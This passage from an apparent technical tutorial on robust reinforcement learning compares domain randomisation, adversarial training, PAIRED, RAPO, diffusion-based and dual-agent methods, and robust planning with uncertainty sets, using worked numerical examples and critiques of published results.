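| Defence against one adversary | Strong in Go, thin in control tasks | Train a new adversary against the frozen policy, within the old limit |
| Distorted values | Only for disturbances of the trained kind | Compare predicted with measured returns, for this policy and an ordinary one |
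| Too little capacity | No direct test of robust training with different network sizes | Double the width of the network and retrain |
| Features of the training environment | Suggestive, from methods that break coincidental links | Change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, and see whether the actions change |

The checks for shared weaknesses, distorted values and irrelevant features should come first because they don't require retraining the robust policy. A new adversary requires a separate training run. Wider sets and larger networks both require retraining the policy. Changing both at once saves time, but if the new policy works, the engineer won't know whether the next project needs more varied training or just a larger network.

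## Widening the training conditions

If the tests show that a policy needs more varied training, the simplest remedy is to change the environment randomly between episodes. Other methods search for environments or disturbances that the policy handles badly, and one of these methods took almost four days to train, compared with half an hour for ordinary PPO. The engineer can also let the policy estimate its conditions while it runs and adapt to them.

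### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation requires a simulator with adjustable parameters. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a value for each parameter, such as payload or floor friction, from its range.
2. Run the policy in that environment for an episode, without showing it the values.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there is enough data for an update.
4. Update the policy with the base learner as usual.

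Widening the training conditions adds no inner loop or second network. Any extra computation comes from the additional environment steps the policy may need because the task is harder.

Measurements and data sheets are the best source for the ranges. If nobody knows how much variation the policy can handle, an automatic curriculum can start with narrow ranges and widen them whenever the policy does well at their edges. The final ranges reflect what the policy can learn, and may be wider or narrower than the real machine requires.

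Wider ranges cover more of the conditions that the policy may meet, but they leave it less practice in each. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, using PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They trained on 18 simulated control tasks, without randomisation and with four levels of it. The table gives the ranges as multiples of the normal values. Its last row shows how many training environments have all five parameters within the narrow range, calculated from these ranges assuming independent draws.

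| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.50 to 1.80 |
| Damping | 0.70 to 1.50 | 0.60 to 1.70 | 0.50 to 2.00 | 0.30 to 3.00 |
| Motor strength | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.50 to 1.60 |
| Friction | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.30 to 2.00 |
| Link length | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
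| Share within the narrow range | 100% | 15% | 2.7% | 0.16% |

Hamed and colleagues then tested the policies in two sets of 15 fixed environments. One set used the narrow ranges. In the other, called "shifted", every parameter lay outside its narrow range but inside its broad one.

In the tests near normal conditions, narrow randomisation often did better than none, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. In the shifted tests, the broad and extensive ranges didn't consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only the broad and extensive ranges fully covered the test conditions. On one task, in which a finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well in the shifted tests even though its range covered none of the test conditions.

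Covering the shifted conditions may not have been enough because only about 3% of the broad training environments, and 0.2% of the extensive ones, have every parameter in the shifted bands. These percentages understate the amount of useful training data, since a network can also learn from similar environments, but varying five parameters over even modest ranges leaves little data for any one combination.

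None of the three algorithms had a consistent advantage under randomisation, so PPO's popularity in robotics probably has more to do with speed. PPO needed more environment steps than SAC or TD-MPC2, but it often reached a good return in less time because it ran 2,048 environments in parallel while the others each ran one.

Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of six training runs for each configuration, so broad randomisation could have produced one good policy and five failures and still looked as good as a method that worked every time. The tests also varied the same physical properties as the training, in the same simulator, so they don't show whether the policies can cope with anything else.

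Very wide ranges can harm performance in the nominal environment. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, varied the motor strength of a simulated arm tenfold during training. PPO's nominal return on this task fell from −5.2 to −15.8. On Hopper, where the body mass varied thirteenfold, it fell from 2,999 to 2,316, but the standard errors were above 430, so this difference could be due to chance. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, randomisation did not lower the nominal return.

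### Training against several adversaries

*Robust reinforcement learning using adversarial populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) proposes training a policy against several adversaries to keep it from overfitting to one.

The leaning robot from the discussion of alternating training illustrates why this could help. Let $x$ be its lean and $y$ the wind, between −1 and 1, and add an energy penalty for leaning, so that the return is $xy-x^2/2$. If the only adversary always blows with $y=1$, the best lean is 1, for a return of 0.5. If a new adversary then blows with $y=-1$, the return falls to −1.5. If the robot instead trains equally often against both adversaries, its best average return comes from standing upright, which earns 0 whatever the wind.

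The benefit depends on the adversaries differing. If both learn to blow from the left, the robot gains nothing over training against one. Starting them from different random weights encourages variety but doesn't guarantee it. Too little variety may be why the Go program still lost to new variants, since its training adversaries all descended from one.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, group the population method with approaches that emphasise worst cases but lack stability and a probabilistic basis. Their experiments don't test this criticism, because they include RARL, which has a single adversary, but no method that uses a population. GRAD also trains against many adversaries, but other features, such as its limit on how fast a disturbance can change, may explain its good results just as well.

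The extra training time depends on how the adversaries share the data. If five adversaries each collect as many environment steps as the policy, and each update takes as long as the policy's, training takes about six times as long as ordinary training. If they divide one adversary's budget between them, training takes about twice as long, but each adversary learns from a fifth of the data. A fair test of the idea would hold the total budget fixed, train with one, three and five adversaries, and attack the finished policies with new adversaries.

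### Letting a teacher choose the environments

Random draws waste training time on environments that are too easy, while an adversary that minimises the return may make the task impossible. Environment design avoids both by choosing environments with high regret. Regret is the difference between the best return any policy could achieve in an environment and the return of the current policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^\theta(\pi')-V^\theta(\pi)$$

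Here $\theta$ describes the environment, such as the walls of a maze, and $V^\theta$ is the expected return in it. If walls block every route to the goal, no policy can obtain any reward, so the regret is zero and the teacher gains no reward for building that maze.

Regret also leads to a different choice of policy. With the three gaits from the section on uncertainty sets, the best returns are 100 on a normal floor, 70 on a slippery one and 40 on oil. The regrets are then:

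| Gait | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Film of oil | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Careful | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Shuffling | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The careful gait has the smallest maximum regret, whereas the worst-case objective selected shuffling once the set of conditions included oil. Minimising regret is less sensitive to an extreme condition like this because every gait receives little reward on oil.

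The best possible policy is unknown in practice, so the teacher needs an estimate of regret. PAIRED, a method from 2020, gets one by training two agents. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, describe the procedure:

1. The teacher, itself a policy, designs an environment.
2. Two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the task in it.
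3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's to estimate regret.
4. Both students learn to raise their own returns, and the teacher learns to raise the difference. The protagonist becomes the finished policy.

If training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist minimises its largest regret. Mediratta and colleagues found that training often doesn't reach one. In a maze, the teacher has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives a single reward, and it tends to settle on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, where the teacher placed 12 points to define a track, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. The teacher could then earn regret with simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track.

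Two other methods don't use a trained teacher. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random environments, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. It estimates regret from how far the agent's results exceeded its own value predictions, which suggests the agent can still improve there. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the environments it keeps, so they can gradually become harder.

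Mediratta and colleagues repaired PAIRED by rewarding the teacher and students for more varied choices, by replacing the teacher with ACCEL's random editor, or by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. They report that their changes outperformed a version of PLR in car racing and matched ACCEL in mazes. These experiments compare ways of selecting environments, so they don't show how much selection improves on plain randomisation. A fair comparison with PAIRED would also have to count the environment steps of both students.

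Selecting training conditions probably helps more in mazes than in walking, because many random mazes are trivial or impossible, whereas a robot can still walk under most combinations of payload and friction within measured ranges.

### RAPO: a worst case that stays plausible

RAPO, the method of Kim and Sreenath, limits how improbable the worst case may be. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution of next states $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simulator's own distribution $\hat p$ is at most $\epsilon$. Searching all these distributions would be impractical, but convex duality turns the problem into a search for one number, $\eta$:

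$$\min_{p:\,D(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor proportional to $e^{-\eta V}$, so low-value states become more likely. Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 10 and 6. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\eta$ is about 0.24, which raises the probability of the worse state from 50% to 72%. The robust value is then 7.12, between the ordinary average of 8 and the minimum of 6.

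The best $\eta$ differs between states, so RAPO trains a small network, AdvNet, to predict it from the state and action. It also keeps an ensemble of simulators with different masses, frictions and motor strengths. Simulator $k$ receives the weight

$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its prior weight, $h_k$ is the average value of the next states it produces, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour harmful simulators. With four equally weighted simulators, values of 100, 95, 90 and 70, and $\beta=0.05$, the weight of the most harmful one rises from 25% to 53%.

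Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal environment and store a batch.
2. For each stored state and action, sample several possible next states from the weighted ensemble.
3. Use AdvNet's $\eta$ to compute a robust value, and set it as the training target.
4. Update the policy with PPO.
5. Recompute the simulators' weights.

The "adversarial rollouts" are therefore mainly pessimistic one-step-ahead estimates. The policy acts in the nominal environment, so a heavier body affects its training targets but not the sequence of states it visits. The full version of the algorithm, as published, also departs from the theory by omitting the final term, $\epsilon/\eta$, from the target. In the example above, this would give a less cautious target of 7.54 instead of 7.12.

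Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to move a load, hung from a cable, along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the harder test, they doubled both limits and the range of random forces. The table gives the tracking error in centimetres and the crash rate in the harder test. As before, EPOpt learns from the episodes with the lowest returns.

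| Method | Crashes | Error, harder conditions | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO cut the error by about a third compared with the next best method and lost almost nothing in training conditions. The errors exclude crashed flights, which probably makes the methods that crashed look better than they were. The crash rates are less certain. The paper reports 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did fly 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

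On Walker2d, RAPO also kept higher returns than the other methods when mass, inertia, friction or motor torque moved outside the trained range. Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting made it less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline. On Ant, RAPO's normalised return rose from 0.50 with four simulators to 0.62 with 16, but 32 gave no further improvement.

Kim and Sreenath gave all methods the same rollout budget but acknowledge that RAPO takes more computation per step. At their usual setting of 16 samples, it needs at least 16 simulated next states for every step the policy takes. All runs in their test of settings finished within 45 minutes, so this sampling is practical in a fast simulator. It is impossible on a real machine, because an engineer can't return the machine to the same state 16 times with a different body each time.

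### Generating bad episodes with a diffusion model

RAPO and domain randomisation both need a list of parameters to vary. AD-RRL, the adversarial diffusion method of Foffano and colleagues, trains in one fixed environment and generates its own difficult experience.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing a little noise at a time. Here the samples are sequences of ten time steps. AD-RRL repeats four steps:

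1. Run the policy in the environment and store what happens.
2. Train the diffusion model on these records, and train a second network to predict the return of a sequence.
3. Generate new sequences, and at each denoising step shift the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Train the policy on the generated sequences.

The aim is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. One can compute it by letting an adversary make bad episodes more likely, but no episode more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before (ten times for $\alpha=0.1$). Foffano and colleagues derived a bound on the shift in step 3 that is meant to keep the generated sequences within this limit.

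After 1.5 million environment steps, AD-RRL had the highest nominal return on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the simulated arm, and it mostly matched or beat the other methods when masses, friction or gravity changed. The comparison with PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it builds on, is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the adversarial part. On Walker2d, AD-RRL scored 4,358 and PolyGRAD 3,489.

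The comparison with PPO is less convincing, because much of AD-RRL's advantage could come from a weak baseline. PPO scored only 1,894 on Walker2d, while Zhang and colleagues reached about 4,620 with two million steps of ordinary PPO, though the settings and versions of the task may differ.

Training AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours per task on a cluster node with an Nvidia A100 card. PolyGRAD took 2 days and 14 hours on a cluster node, so the adversarial version needed about 50% more time. PPO, with or without domain randomisation, took half an hour on a laptop. Because the machines differ, the exact ratio of computation is unknown, but it is larger than the 184-fold gap in time. When Foffano and colleagues gave the simpler methods twice as many steps, AD-RRL still performed as well or better on average, although M2TD3 overtook it on Walker2d with changed physics. But the laptop could have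 run about 276 million steps of PPO in AD-RRL's 92 hours, so a comparison at equal time would be much less favourable to AD-RRL.

AD-RRL makes more sense when each environment step is expensive, for instance on a real machine, or when the simulator has no adjustable parameters. It can fail when conditions change drastically, because the model generates sequences that are plausible in the training environment. The guidance also assumes that small changes in a state cause small changes in the outcome, which is doubtful when a foot hits the ground.

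### Two agents that disturb each other's perception

None of these methods stops a policy from relying on an irrelevant detail, such as the red frame around the warehouse door. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem for policies that work from images.

They describe an image as a situation $u$, such as the positions of the player and the obstacles, drawn in a style $\phi_m$, such as the colours of level $m$. A policy that generalises should choose the same actions for $\phi_1(u)$ and $\phi_2(u)$. Penalising the policy directly for choosing different actions would require the program to redraw each situation in another style, which it usually can't do.

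Xie and Zhang train two agents of the same design. Each has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a policy network, which picks an action from those features. Both encoders receive the same image but produce somewhat different features. Each agent learns to keep its own actions stable despite this difference and to make the difference disrupt the other agent's policy as much as possible. The method doesn't need a list of irrelevant details or an adjustable simulator.

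They report significantly better generalisation for both agents than for the baselines on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, especially at the hard difficulty. Their theory gives weaker support. They prove that the average return over all levels is at least

$$\text{training return}-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $M$ the probability that a random level belongs to the training set. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=0.9$, the possible loss is 20 times the largest reward. If the training levels are a tiny fraction of all levels, $M$ is close to zero and the possible loss is about 200 times the largest reward, which is the full range that returns can have. The bound then guarantees nothing.

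The difference between two encoders is also only a proxy for a difference in style. If both agents have learned to drive towards red, their features may share a cue that will fail in the next building. The main overhead is a second set of networks, which roughly doubles the network computation.

### Adapting to current conditions

The methods described so far can all produce a single fixed rule, which has to compromise when different conditions call for different actions. A policy with memory can instead estimate the conditions from recent observations and actions. For example, if a force of 20 newtons accelerates a load by 4 metres per second squared, the load has a mass of 5 kg, and if the same force produces only 2.5, the mass is 8 kg. The policy could not work out the load's mass from its latest position and speed alone.

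An engineer can use domain randomisation to train either a recurrent network or a feedforward network that takes the last few dozen observations and actions as input. Another option is to train a policy in simulation with the true parameters as input, then train a second network to estimate those parameters from recent history. On the real machine, the policy uses the estimates instead.

In the gait example, a fixed careful gait earns 80 on a normal floor and 70 on a slippery one. An adaptive robot could walk carefully for the first tenth of an episode, identify the floor, and then use the better gait. It would earn 98 on a normal floor and still 70 on a slippery one.

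Adaptation works only if conditions last long enough for the policy to identify them and then use what it has learned. Payload and motor wear usually do. If an adversary chooses new physics at every step, past steps give no information about the next one. A sudden patch of ice is also a problem, because the robot keeps walking fast until it updates its estimate. The policy can detect some conditions only when they are already dangerous. For example, a gentle step can feel the same on tarmac and on ice, so the robot may not detect the ice until it slips.

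Memory also makes training harder. Packer and colleagues found that PPO did much worse with a recurrent network than without one, even when the environment parameters were fixed. A policy with memory can also misidentify conditions outside its training range and adapt to the wrong ones. A fixed robust policy is safer when conditions change quickly or one mistake ends the task.

### Choosing between them

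| Method | What it needs | What it adds to training | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Adjustable simulator, sensible ranges | More environment steps | Ranges too wide to learn, or the real change is missing from them |
| Several adversaries | A realistic limit on their strength | Data and updates for each adversary | They all learn the same attack |
| PAIRED | A way to generate environments | A second student and a teacher | The protagonist falls behind the antagonist |
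| RAPO | A simulator that can restart from any state with different physics | Several simulated next states per step | Real dynamics unlike anything in the ensemble |
| AD-RRL | Only the nominal environment | Days on a graphics card | Extreme changes, abrupt dynamics |
| Dual-agent training | Image observations | A second agent | Both agents rely on the same irrelevant detail |
| Adaptation from history | Conditions that last | Memory and harder training | Sudden changes |

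Parameters that are easy to measure should be measured before their training ranges are widened. Weighing a payload takes a few minutes and removes one dimension from the uncertainty set. With the extensive ranges of Hamed and colleagues, only about one training environment in 600 has all five parameters near normal. If measurements confine mass and link length to the narrow ranges, the proportion rises to one in 35. Better measurement is also the right response when a policy handles every simulated condition but fails on the real machine, because the simulator is then probably missing something that wider ranges won't supply.

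Domain randomisation is the sensible default for uncertain physical properties. It takes little extra work, and Chen and colleagues found that SAC trained this way was the best online method on Hopper when the dynamics changed. The engineer can start with narrow ranges, widen them one level at a time, and stop when returns on separate test conditions no longer improve. The engineer can also repeat training several times at each level to check whether wider ranges make it less reliable.

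An adversary is worth the extra computation when random draws are unlikely to find the harmful cases. Sensor errors are the clearest example. On Walker2d, random errors barely reduced the return of ordinary PPO, but an attack within the same limit removed most of it, so training with random errors would give the policy little practice against the worst ones. For physical parameters, the engineer should add an adversary only if a policy trained on randomised values fails under rare combinations that the machine could meet, and should limit how fast the adversary can change the parameters.

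## Robust planning when there are too many states to list

Training with adversaries or randomised environments finds harmful conditions by trial and error, so it may miss the worst ones. The planning methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate the worst case exactly, but they store a value for every state in a table, and a robot has far too many states for that. Researchers have therefore replaced the table with functions that estimate the values, but the guarantees then depend on further assumptions.

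### The robust Bellman equation

Written for Q-values, the robust Bellman equation of these planning methods is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_b Q(s',b)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may choose after action $a$ in state $s$. The planner starts with any table of values and replaces every entry by the right-hand side. Replacing one entry is called a backup. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the error is below 1% of its initial size after 44 sweeps.

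The result is a guarantee that an engineer can interpret. As Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, if the engineer builds the set from measurements so that it contains the machine's true transition probabilities with probability 95%, the policy earns at least its calculated worst-case return with probability at least 95%.

### What rectangular means

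There are two kinds of rectangular set. The equation above assumes an sa-rectangular set, $\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, in which the adversary can choose separately for every pair of state and action. In an s-rectangular set, $\prod_s\mathcal{P}(s)$, it can choose separately for every state, but its choice for one action may restrict its choices for other actions in the same state.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets differ. A robot repeatedly leaves its base through one of two corridors. One corridor leads to a part worth a reward of 1 and the other to a dead end, and the robot then returns to base. If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary can make both corridors dead ends, and the robot earns nothing. If the set is s-rectangular and one corridor must be open, the robot can toss a coin and succeed on half of its trips, for a return of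 2.37 with $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking the same corridor would earn nothing because the adversary could make it the dead end, so the best policy has to randomise.

Memory can also help. If the adversary has to keep the same corridor open forever, the robot learns from its first trip which one is open, and its return rises to 4.29. But if the adversary may also draw the open corridor at random for each trip, the robot learns nothing useful from its first trip, and the coin toss is optimal again. This second set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For convex s-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy without memory.

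Rectangularity makes planning tractable because it lets the adversary choose separately for each state, just as an agent with a memoryless policy chooses its action probabilities separately for each state. For a fixed policy, the adversary therefore faces an ordinary decision process, as ATLA's adversary does. It can minimise the value in each state separately, and the resulting choices combine into a single environment in the permitted set.

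### The price of rectangularity

Real disturbances in different states are often related. Suppose a robot crosses two bridges in a steady wind. If the wind blows from the left, the robot loses 10 points on the first bridge and none on the second, and wind from the right does the reverse. The robot can therefore lose only 10 points in total. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between the bridges, so the worst case used in planning is a loss of 20 points. Limiting how fast a disturbance can change, as in time-constrained training, reduces this kind of pessimism but breaks the rectangular structure.

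*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, a planner can solve the problem through a Bellman equation only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular or sa-rectangular. A different set can allow this under extra conditions, but some rectangular set then gives the same answers, so the other set makes the model no more realistic.

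Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that general robust problems are NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). They also showed that the best policy may need memory. For s-rectangular sets, however, they found a method that computes an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time, according to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024). This means that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

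Even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that turns a famous puzzle into a robust decision process. The puzzle asks whether a network of roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once:

1. Make each town a state and give the agent no choice of action, so that only the adversary decides where it goes.
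2. Pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in the starting town, and nothing elsewhere.
3. Require the probabilities of leaving each town to sum to 1, as usual, and the probabilities of entering each town to sum to 1 as well.

The adversary keeps the agent away from the starting town for as long as possible. With $n$ towns, the entry condition limits the average time between visits to $n$ steps, so the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach this minimum only if a complete round trip exists. With three towns and $\gamma=0.9$, a complete trip gives a return of 3.69, while a loop between two towns gives 5.26. A method that always calculated the worst case quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The entry condition causes the difficulty because it links the probabilities of leaving different towns.

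Despite this result, some uncertainty sets that link states may still allow fast methods. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that an earlier hardness proof relies on many linear constraints, and instead studies sets with a single constraint on the total disturbance. Even so, nearly all work on large state spaces assumes rectangular sets.

### One backup with a contamination set

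A contamination set is the simplest rectangular set to calculate with. With weight $1-\rho$ the next state follows the nominal environment, and with weight $\rho$ nature may move the agent to any state at all. The worst choice is always the state with the lowest value, so the backup is

$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\rho\min_{x}V(x)\right]$$

With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9, an expected next value of 10, a lowest value of 2 and $\rho=0.1$, the ordinary backup is $1+0.9\times10=10$ and the robust backup is $1+0.9\times(0.9\times10+0.1\times2)=9.28$.

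The planner has to find the lowest value over all states, including those the agent never reaches in normal operation. If a search of recorded states found no value below 6, the backup would be 9.64, and half of the correction for robustness would be missing.

An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. If we divide the range of each number in the state into ten bins, Hopper's 11 numbers give $10^{11}$ cells. A large server could store one value for each cell in about 400 gigabytes. But with ten settings for each of Hopper's three motors, there are $10^{14}$ state-action pairs, and a simulator that produces 100,000 steps a second would need 32 years to try each pair once. A humanoid whose state has 123 numbers gives $10^{123}$ cells, which no computer could store.

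With the contamination set, the lowest value is a single number, so if $\rho$ is the same everywhere, it adds the same amount to every backup and doesn't affect which action is best. The robust policy can then be found by ordinary planning with a discount of $\gamma(1-\rho)$, or 0.81 in the example. This policy gives less weight to future rewards, which may not be what an engineer worried about slippery floors wants. The lowest value still determines the guaranteed return, and it affects the choice of action when $\rho$ differs between actions.

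### Dual forms

Other sets have a more useful shortcut, a dual form like the one that RAPO uses for Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets. The planner searches over only one or two numbers, and the averages involve only next states from the nominal environment. The set based on total variation contains every distribution that moves at most a share $\sigma$ of the probability. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) give its dual form, which goes back to Iyengar:

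$$\min_p\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\alpha}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\min(V,\alpha)]-\sigma\left(\alpha-\min_xV(x)\right)\right\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the nominal distribution, and the planner treats any value above the cutoff $\alpha$ as equal to $\alpha$. Suppose the next state is worth 12 or 8 with equal probability, so the average is again 10. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a lowest value of 2, the best cutoff is 12, and the robust average is $10-0.1\times(12-2)=9$. The adversary achieves this by moving a probability of 0.1 from the best next state to the worst state anywhere.

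For the chi-square divergence, which penalises large relative changes in probability, the dual form subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\min_p\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_\alpha\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\min(V,\alpha)]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(\min(V,\alpha))}\right\}$$

The table compares the sets, including KL, in the same example. The sizes aren't equivalent, because 0.1 means something different for each measure.

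| Set, size 0.1 | Robust average of next value | Backup | Needs the lowest value of all states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary planning) | 10 | 10 | No |
| Contamination | 9.20 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Total variation | 9.00 | 9.10 | Yes |
| Chi-square | 9.37 | 9.43 | No |
| KL | 9.12 | 9.21 | No |

Planning with chi-square and KL sets doesn't require the lowest value, because these sets only change the probabilities of next states that the nominal environment can produce. This makes them convenient to learn from samples, but it also limits the protection they provide. If a foot never slips in the simulator, no chi-square or KL set around that simulator includes a slip, however large the set is.

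Stopping can be safer than planning when the real machine may reach states that never occurred in training. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove guarantees that hold under any change of dynamics for policies that imitate an expert, provided the policy may stop. Their method needs recordings of the states the expert passes through in the new environment.

### Why estimated values can run away

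Dual forms simplify each backup, but a planner still can't perform one for every cell, so it has to estimate values with a function. The simplest is linear, $Q(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists chosen features of the situation and $w$ their weights. With 50 features, the planner stores 50 numbers instead of $10^{14}$. Tamar and colleagues applied this approach to robust problems in 2014. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists that work among methods for tables or linear functions that have only asymptotic guarantees. Such guarantees show that a method succeeds with unlimited data, but not how much data is enough.

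The function can also remove the property that makes planning converge. Suppose there are two states, all rewards are zero, and a single feature has the value 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If the feature's weight is $w$, the estimated values are $w$ and $2w$, and the correct weight is zero. In the nominal environment, the agent stays in the first state, so all the data come from there, but the adversary may move it to the second.

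If the weight starts at −1, an ordinary backup in the first state gives $0.9\times(-1)=-0.9$, and the error shrinks. In a robust backup, the adversary picks the second state, whose estimated value is −2, so the result is −1.8. Fitting the function to this result changes the weight to −1.8. The next round changes it to −3.24, and the estimate diverges because the planner corrects the first state while the adversary uses an uncorrected estimate for the second.

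In this example, the weight would shrink if the discount were below 0.5. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) report in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that earlier theory often assumes either a small discount factor or transition probabilities that are themselves linear in the features. Practical tasks commonly use a discount of 0.99, so the small-discount results seldom apply. More recently, *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) has addressed learning from a limited amount of data collected in one continuous run.

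### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti and colleagues went beyond linear functions with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which uses total-variation uncertainty sets. It learns from a fixed record of actions in the nominal environment and needs no samples from any disturbed environment.

The dual form for these sets contains the lowest value of all states, which is infeasible to find when a network represents the values. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume there is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave, such as when a robot has collapsed and can't get up. If rewards are never negative, the fail state has the lowest possible value, zero, so no search is needed. This assumption is reasonable for many walking tasks, but not when penalties for energy use can make the reward negative, because a struggling robot's state may then have a lower value than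 a collapsed robot's.

Solving for a separate cutoff at every state and action would also take too long, so a second function, $g(s,a)$, learns to predict all the cutoffs. Each round has three steps:

1. Given the current values $V$, fit $g$ by minimising the average of $\max(0,\,g(s,a)-V(s'))-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$ over the recorded transitions, where $\rho$ is now the size of the total-variation set.
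2. For each transition, compute the target $r+\gamma\left[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-\max(0,\,g(s,a)-V(s'))\right]$.
3. Fit a new Q-function to the targets by least squares, and return to step 1.

The loss in step 1 makes $g$ a quantile of the next state's value. With $\rho=0.1$, $g$ learns the value that 90% of next states don't exceed. If the next state is worth 12 or 8 with equal probability, $g$ is 12. The bracket in step 2 is then 10.8 when the recorded next state is worth 12 and 6.8 when it is worth 8, an average of 8.8. The adversary gets the same result by moving a probability of 0.1 from the state worth 12 to the fail state.

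The guarantee requires three more assumptions. The first, coverage, is that the share of time any policy spends on any state-action pair in the nominal environment is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times that pair's share of the data. If some policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C$ is at least 10,000. If the data omit a situation that some policy can reach, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

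The others concern the two function classes. Completeness requires that a robust backup of any function in the Q-function's class gives another function in the class, up to an average squared error of $\varepsilon_c$. This rules out the kind of mismatch in the two-state example. Dual realisability requires the class for $g$ to contain cutoffs that are optimal up to an error of $\varepsilon_d$.

With $N$ transitions, $K$ rounds and function classes of sizes $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$, the worst-case return then falls short of the best possible by at most

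$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_d)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The terms represent unfinished planning, functions that don't fit, and too little data. The last term grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, although the problem then turns into ordinary learning, so this part of the bound probably reflects the proof rather than the task.

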